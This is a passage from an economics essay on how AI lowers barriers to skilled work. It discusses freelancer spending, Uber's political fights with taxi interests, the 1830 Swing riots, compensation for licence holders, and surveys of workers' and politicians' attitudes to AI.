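Many firms cut their spending on freelancers well before agents could finish whole projects. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to study firms that were hiring through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, by which time more than half of the firms had stopped using them. The share spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. This increase was several times larger than the marketplaces' decline, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers.

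Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on marketplaces with firms that had used them little. Among the heaviest users, each dollar of lost marketplace spending came with only 3 cents of extra AI spending. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

Both figures leave out part of the cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work, because they exclude payments to other AI companies and the time of employees who now do the work with AI. The heaviest users' marketplace spending had also been higher in late 2021, so some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Firms often hire freelancers for temporary projects, so firms chosen because they were hiring freelancers in early 2022 would probably have hired fewer later anyway. That would make AI look like a cheaper replacement than it is. Stevens doesn't claim that total demand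 for labour fell.

### The work clients still buy

Other clients are buying different combinations of work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation gained share. Of 63 types of work, 43 were either common in ChatGPT conversations and lost share on Upwork, or uncommon and gained share, as would be expected if clients were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers.

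Chin and colleagues also looked at postings that asked for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output. In these, 8.4 per cent of task pairs were ones clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings. Nearly all the rare pairs joined two tasks that were each already common. For example, a client might now want one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

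Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were 52 per cent higher than for other projects in the same type of work and month. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. Rates should have risen further if few freelancers could do the new combinations, so this work seems to provide jobs without restoring much of the extra pay that scarce skills earn.

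The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers work well together. Their data on task combinations also end in 2025, when the best agents could complete very few whole projects. Once agents can combine several tasks, clients may no longer need a person to do it.

### What might stop the sequence

Someone has to be liable for mistakes. Waymo runs its own cars, so it can measure how often they crash and plan for the cost. A company that offers a general chatbot can't easily do the same for mistakes in every contract its users draft. Clients who want someone to hold responsible will still hire a person, but they are likely to choose one with a licence, insurance or a reputation, so liability protects incumbents better than newcomers.

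Newcomers often compete on price, where machines are hardest to beat. Latif (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* that freelancers in developing countries have long won foreign jobs by charging less, and that AI threatens this advantage. The 52 freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi reported growing competition, but a survey this small can't show how much income they lost.

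Distrust also slows automation. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, only 5 per cent of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride service in the past year, while about 28 per cent had used a ride service with a driver. Many doubted that driverless cars were safe. This distrust may do little to hold back automation in the long run, since people can change their minds after a few uneventful rides.

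Work that requires someone to be present is harder to eliminate, and automation can create more of it. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes the researcher Leah Kaplan, who explains that removing the driver splits the driver's work into new roles such as remote operation, customer support and fleet maintenance. But one remote operator can presumably serve several cars, and a laid-off driver may not live near the depot or know how to repair a sensor.

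Demand may grow enough to keep people employed alongside machines. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo. Their total rides rose 11 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell at almost the same rate as those of people who never tried Waymo, so many of their Waymo rides were probably extra trips. But these customers were unusually heavy early users, and growing demand protects drivers only while there are too few driverless cars to meet it.

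### How to tell when a job has moved to the next step

A growing share of workers without the usual training is the sign that technology has gone from helping experts do a job to making the job easier to enter. Faster work by the same people is not enough to show this change.

Researchers need to compare the amount of finished work with the amount paid for to detect customers doing the work themselves. If companies publish more translated pages every year but buy fewer hours of translation and correction, they have stopped hiring people for part of the work. A fall in paid hours alone could mean that companies want fewer translations.

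The last step to full automation comes when customers no longer spend their own time on the work. Clients who write instructions and check results are still doing part of the job, even if they are unpaid. In Utah's prescription trials, that step would come when AI could issue a prescription without any doctor reviewing it.

For taxis, the most useful figure would be the total hours people spend driving passengers for pay in each city. If those hours fall while total rides rise, machines are replacing drivers. Drivers' trips per hour don't distinguish easier entry from automation, because they fall both when more drivers join and when passengers switch to driverless cars.

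## Who supports and who resists AI when it threatens pay rather than jobs?

When a technology makes skilled work easier to enter, workers already in the field lose the extra pay they earned because their skill was scarce, while newcomers, customers and the tool's owner gain. The gains may be larger than the losses, but that doesn't determine who prevails politically, because people with a lot at stake have more reason to get involved than people with a little.

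### Small groups with a lot to lose

Suppose a city must decide whether to let an app compete with its 1,000 taxi drivers. Each driver would lose $3,000 a year, or $3 million in total. Each of 600,000 passengers would save $6, or $3.6 million in total. Only the drivers have enough at stake individually to justify spending an afternoon at a council meeting.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), but he also explained why even the drivers would find it hard to organise. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000 and raises the chance of keeping the app out from 25 to 75 per cent. If every driver gives $100, each can expect to be $1,500 a year better off. But one driver's $100 raises the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $1.50 a year to that driver, so each would rather let the others pay. Some organisations avoid this problem because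 membership is compulsory by law, as it is for lawyers in many American states. Others offer benefits only to members. The American Medical Association, one of Olson's examples, lobbied for doctors but also gave them journals and help with malpractice suits. Doctors and lawyers therefore have an advantage over programmers and translators, who would have to build such an organisation first.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out, citing occupational licensing as evidence. Uber made the same complaint about taxis in *On Consumers, Competition & Collusion*, objecting that taxi companies held most of the seats on the commission that regulated taxis in St Louis. Uber had an obvious interest in this argument, but the dentists on North Carolina's dental board were in much the same position as the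 St Louis taxi companies.

Potential newcomers play little part in these fights. Someone who would start driving for a living next year if the law changed probably doesn't know it yet, belongs to no drivers' association, and can't be sure of getting any work. Newcomers also gain less than it seems, because each one earns less as more of them enter.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

When technology makes skilled work easier to enter, most existing workers keep their jobs, so they can still meet, pay union dues and strike. Automation can eliminate the workplace and often the union with it, as the union loses members and money just when it needs them. English farm labourers in 1830 had few unions, and most could not vote. They burned barns and broke machines instead, in more than 3,000 incidents known as the Swing riots.

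Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Women and boys could operate it, so the men faced some new competition from other workers as well as automation.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to count machines in 9,674 parishes, then compared the count with records of unrest between 1830 and 1832. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

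Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so this gap may understate the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. Clay parishes had been no more or less prone to unrest before 1830. From this comparison, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

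That figure must be too high for the effect of a single machine. The data include about 600 machines, which at that rate would have caused 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The estimate is probably inflated because most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3 riots.

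The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. This is a simple correlation, but it suggests that professionals will fight AI harder if it lowers pay in many professions at once and leaves them nowhere better to go.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. But the violence may have slowed the spread of new technology. In a 2017 version of the paper, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in riot areas were slower to adopt it for decades afterwards, though the published version doesn't include this result.

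### How Uber beat the taxi trade

Taxi companies mostly failed to keep Uber out of American cities, although Olson's argument suggests they should have succeeded. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that 31 of them approved ride-hailing. Existing interest groups limited these approvals only somewhat.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes how Uber mobilised its riders and drivers to lobby for rules it could accept. Uber began by disregarding the taxi rules, and by the time cities and states came to write new ones, large numbers of people were already using the service. Passengers who wouldn't go to a council meeting to save $6 may well press a button, so Uber put one in its app. In 2015, when New York proposed a cap on the company's growth, Uber added a "De Blasio" mode, named after the mayor, that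 showed 25-minute waits. The city dropped the plan within days, though it imposed a cap three years later. Edelman, in *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process*, objects that Uber gave its users incomplete information and treated them like pawns.

Olson's theory is consistent with this outcome. Passengers couldn't organise themselves, but a company that expects to collect much of the gain can afford to pay for the whole campaign. The fight was therefore between two organised groups, and passengers supported one of them.

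Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* (2016) attributes Uber's expansion to the political influence that its wealth bought. Lobbying did help. The Nation reports that the governor of Texas signed a law that stops cities from setting tighter rules than the state's. But lobbying doesn't explain why so many passengers were willing to help Uber. Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town* describes Washington taxis that had no meters until 2008, and drivers who often insisted on cash and were notorious for driving past Black customers. The taxi industry might have found more allies if it had treated its customers better.

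The taxi trade lost in some countries but not in others. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) compared the United States, Germany and Sweden and found that responses to Uber ranged from a warm welcome to legal bans. Uber brought the same app to all three but faced different laws and coalitions of opponents, so technology alone doesn't decide who wins.

### Who spoke for the new drivers?

*Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier et al., 2017) explains why the newcomers who drove for Uber rarely managed to organise to defend their pay. Some drove full-time and others for only an hour or two a day, so they wanted different things. Nearly half stopped within a year. When drivers went on strike by switching off their apps, the shortage raised fares, which tempted other drivers back onto the road. Most protests were small, often with fewer than 30 people. The largest, in New York in 2014, drew more than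 a thousand drivers. It persuaded Uber to withdraw a rule that made drivers of its premium cars accept cheaper rides, but not to reverse its fare cuts.

Other organisations spoke for the drivers for their own reasons. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which mainly represented taxi drivers, argued that Uber drivers were employees, a status it had never sought for taxi drivers. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a way to limit Uber's competition with taxis. A machinists' union set up a guild for Uber drivers in New York, and the guild agreed not to challenge the drivers' status as contractors in return for a grievance procedure.

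Uber mobilised drivers, but it fought hardest against rules that would give them employees' rights or limit how many people could drive. A limit would have protected the pay of those already on the app. Uber supported newcomers who wanted to start driving but opposed them once they wanted to earn more. AI companies may act similarly, since they gain when beginners use their tools to sell code or designs, whether or not those beginners make a decent living.

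### Paying the losers

Governments can also compensate incumbents. When the Australian state of Victoria opened its taxi market in 2017, it paid licence owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. A levy of A$1 on every taxi and ride-hailing trip funded the payments, so passengers gave up part of their gains. Many owners still lost heavily, since Melbourne licences had once sold for about A$500,000.

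New York acted later and under more pressure. In 2021, after taxi drivers held a 15-day hunger strike near City Hall, the city and the largest medallion lender agreed to cut eligible loans to $200,000, less than half of what many owners had owed. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the remaining $170,000.

The case for such payments is that people bought permits under rules the government had made, and sometimes from the government itself. The case against them is that the permits were valuable because they kept passengers short of taxis, and that most workers get nothing when technology lowers their pay. The claim seems strongest for recent buyers, who had little time to profit from the shortage.

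Both schemes compensated people for a permit, which, unlike a skill, has a legal owner and a market price. To compensate a translator, a government would have to work out how much of her income came from scarcity and how much of the drop in her income AI caused. Economists can't yet do this even for translators as a group. Drivers who rented their cabs had little claim under these schemes, although some of them had lost income too.

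Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, argues that cities should regulate taxis and app cars together, mostly more lightly than they used to regulate taxis. Lighter rules would lower taxi owners' costs without public money, but they would not help a London cabbie who has already spent three years studying for the Knowledge.

### Do workers fear AI, or other people using it?

If AI made an occupation easier to enter, workers already in it would have to worry about competition from other people as well as from machines. No major survey seems to ask workers whether they expect AI to let more people do their job for less, though several ask similar questions.

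The OECD's 2024 survey covered 27,000 people in 27 countries. Thomas reports in *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth* that about a third of workers thought it likely that an AI tool would take over their job in the next five years. About a third also expected to lose their job to a person who offers a similar service on an internet platform. This fear of losing work to another person was almost equally common among graduates (34 per cent) and everyone else (33 per cent), whereas two years earlier it had been 5 percentage points more common among graduates. The question about platforms comes closest to measuring fear of newcomers, but it doesn't mention AI as the reason for the competition, and it is about losing a job rather than earning less.

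The Next Web's *OECD* (2023) reports that in an earlier OECD survey, three in five workers in finance and manufacturing feared losing their job to AI within ten years, and two in five worried that it would lower wages. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder's *3 in 5 workers fear being replaced by AI*. Workers could expect lower wages either because AI makes it easier for others to enter their occupation or because it automates their work, and the survey answers don't show which they had in mind.

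Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, they asked participants how likely they were to lose their job to a machine, and separately how likely they were to lose it because they lacked technological skill or to someone with more of it.

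Using ChatGPT didn't change the fear of machines. But among people without a degree, the share who feared losing out to someone better with technology rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Among graduates it went from 11 to 8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. If people saw AI as a tool that evens out skill, those with less education should have felt safer. However, Haslberger and colleagues compared many groups and questions, so one of these differences might be due to chance. The question was also about rivals who are better with technology, whereas workers already in an occupation that is opening up face rivals with less training.

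Employers' complaints about resistance to AI are ambiguous in the same way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software. Half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. A worker can become replaceable because software can do the job or because a cheaper person can do it with software.

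In the survey, resisters earned $65,645 on average and adopters earned $81,526. Managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt AI, so this difference doesn't show that adopting it raises pay. The difference is some evidence against the idea that people with the most valuable skills resist most. The claim that adopters earn more deserves particular caution because the company that paid for the survey has an interest in firms buying software.

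### Why exposed workers often like AI

High earners were also more hopeful in a June 2026 poll of 1,533 American workers, which Ipsos conducted for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group that campaigns on inequality. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports that 40 per cent of those earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning less than $50,000. Ten per cent of the lower-paid group expected AI to replace them, compared with 5 per cent of the higher-paid group. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of all respondents thought the benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6 per cent thought workers would benefit most. Groundwork's campaigning may have influenced its choice of questions and headlines.

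In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) used surveys and experiments in Western Europe and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that this is because they expect the gains in earnings from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs.

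Older automation had different effects. A 2022 review by Gallego and Kurer, cited by Haslberger and colleagues, found that the workers hurt most by technological change tend to support the populist right or other parties that oppose the status quo, while the winners support the status quo. In several studies, workers at risk wanted benefits and redistribution more than training. Experiments have found weaker effects. When Gallego and colleagues told people in Spain about the risks of technology, they became more supportive of slowing it down but not of compensation.

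Arithmetic suggests why a fall in pay might not lead a professional to support redistribution. Suppose the average income is $70,000, and the government taxes everyone 10 per cent and shares the money equally, so that each person gets $7,000.

| | Income before AI | Net gain from the scheme | Income after AI | Net gain from the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, after easier entry | $200,000 | −$13,000 | $150,000 | −$8,000 |
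| Translator, after easier entry | $80,000 | −$1,000 | $50,000 | +$2,000 |
| Clerk, after automation | $50,000 | +$2,000 | $0 | +$7,000 |

The lawyer has lost far more money than the translator, but she would still pay more into the scheme than she would get back. She would do better to spend her political effort on keeping newcomers out of her profession. If she feared losing her job entirely, she would have more reason to want the scheme as a kind of insurance.

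But people don't vote only on their own finances. In the British experiment, those who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat or want the government to limit it. They also placed themselves further to the left and were more supportive of public retraining. Haslberger and colleagues think using the tool made people confident about themselves and concerned for others. The shift may not last, since it followed a survey of about half an hour, and some people may have called themselves left-wing mainly because they had just endorsed left-wing policies.

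People's views on AI seem to depend on what they expect to happen to them as well as on how exposed their job is. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of four countries, workers who reported more AI exposure in their own jobs viewed its wider effects more favourably. Workers who thought AI was harming jobs in their industry tended to want more redistribution. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24 per cent of British workers expected to lose from AI and 10 per cent expected to gain. The two groups showed similar support for redistribution but disagreed about immigration and about spending on education and training. These results are compatible with Lall's if many exposed workers don't expect to lose. Their politics could change quickly if their pay starts to fall.

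### Pay gaps and optimism across countries

Countries differ even more than income groups do. In a 2025 survey, 74 per cent of Nigerians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz compared this measure of optimism with professional pay in 37 countries. People were less optimistic in countries where senior professionals earned more (a correlation of −0.44), and more optimistic where junior professionals earned a higher multiple of the minimum wage (0.64). Both correlations remained after they controlled for the share of people with higher education.

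Hopes of entering professional work could explain this. Where professionals earn far more than the minimum wage, an ordinary worker has more to gain if AI opens their work to more people. But these are correlations between national averages, and poorer countries differ from rich ones in many other ways. Steele and Cruz mention that people in emerging economies may see AI as infrastructure that improves workers' skills, and that cheap open models may have made China more optimistic. The averages also don't show which people are optimistic. If the prospect of entering better-paid work made people hopeful, the low-paid should be more hopeful than professionals in the same country, but in the American poll they were less hopeful.

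### What politicians propose

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work and to classify the remedies that speakers proposed. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work were less than 1 per cent of the total.

| Response | Share of proposals mentioned |
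|---|---|
| Helping people and firms adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as benefits or a basic income | 2.3% |

The mainstream right and the radical right mostly wanted to promote AI, although workers at risk from automation have been more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards adoption. Greens were evenly split between promoting and regulating AI, and the radical left most clearly favoured restricting it. Parties in government were keener on AI than parties in opposition. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes evidence that voters' views on AI and jobs are starting to follow party lines.

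None of the four categories deals specifically with who may do skilled work. Professions may prefer this, because disputes over which tasks a nurse or a chatbot may perform usually go to a licensing board or specialist committee, where few voters are watching and an organised profession has the most influence. Compensation is also rarely discussed, which suggests that professionals who lose pay can't rely on getting a payout like the one Victoria's taxi owners received.

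### Will professionals resist more effectively?

Professionals have advantages that weavers and farm labourers lacked: money, permanent organisations and the legal knowledge to draft a bill or challenge a law in court. They can also argue credibly that bad work is dangerous, since patients and clients often can't judge its quality. Courts and legislatures will therefore take doctors' warnings about AI prescriptions more seriously than they took taxi drivers' warnings about ride-hailing apps.

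The professions also face stronger opponents than taxi drivers did. AI companies can fund a campaign, as Uber did, and can reach their users directly. Many buyers of professional work are hospitals, insurers and large firms, which, unlike scattered taxi passengers, already have lobbyists. They would save a great deal if medical or legal work became cheaper. A broad alliance of professions would also be hard to hold together, because members of one profession are customers of the others. A doctor may want strict rules for AI in medicine and still welcome a cheap contract written by a chatbot.

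Professions are also divided internally. The partners who own a law firm profit if AI lets them hire fewer or cheaper associates, while the associates lose. If partners have more say in the bar association, it may work harder to defend the rule that only a lawyer can sign a document than to defend junior lawyers' pay. *What is Work For?* also found that people who work mainly for money differed politically from those who work for other reasons, and that the differences were at least as large among white-collar workers as among manual and service workers.

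A profession that already has a licence has more reason to defend it than to seek redistribution or a ban on AI. Redistribution would cost most of its members money, and a ban would take away a tool that many of them like. A rule that lets professionals use AI but stops others from selling the same service would let them become more productive without facing new competition. The Illinois law on therapy does this to some extent. Illustrators, translators and programmers have no licence to defend, so they have more reason to oppose AI tools, bargain over their use or ask for income support.

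Starting late could weaken all of these efforts. In Autor and Thompson's model, skilled workers' pay can keep rising until machines take over the last task that kept others out. Professionals who judge AI by how it has affected them so far would therefore have little reason to resist before that point. By then, many of their clients might already depend on the cheaper service, as Uber's passengers did by the time cities tried to regulate it.
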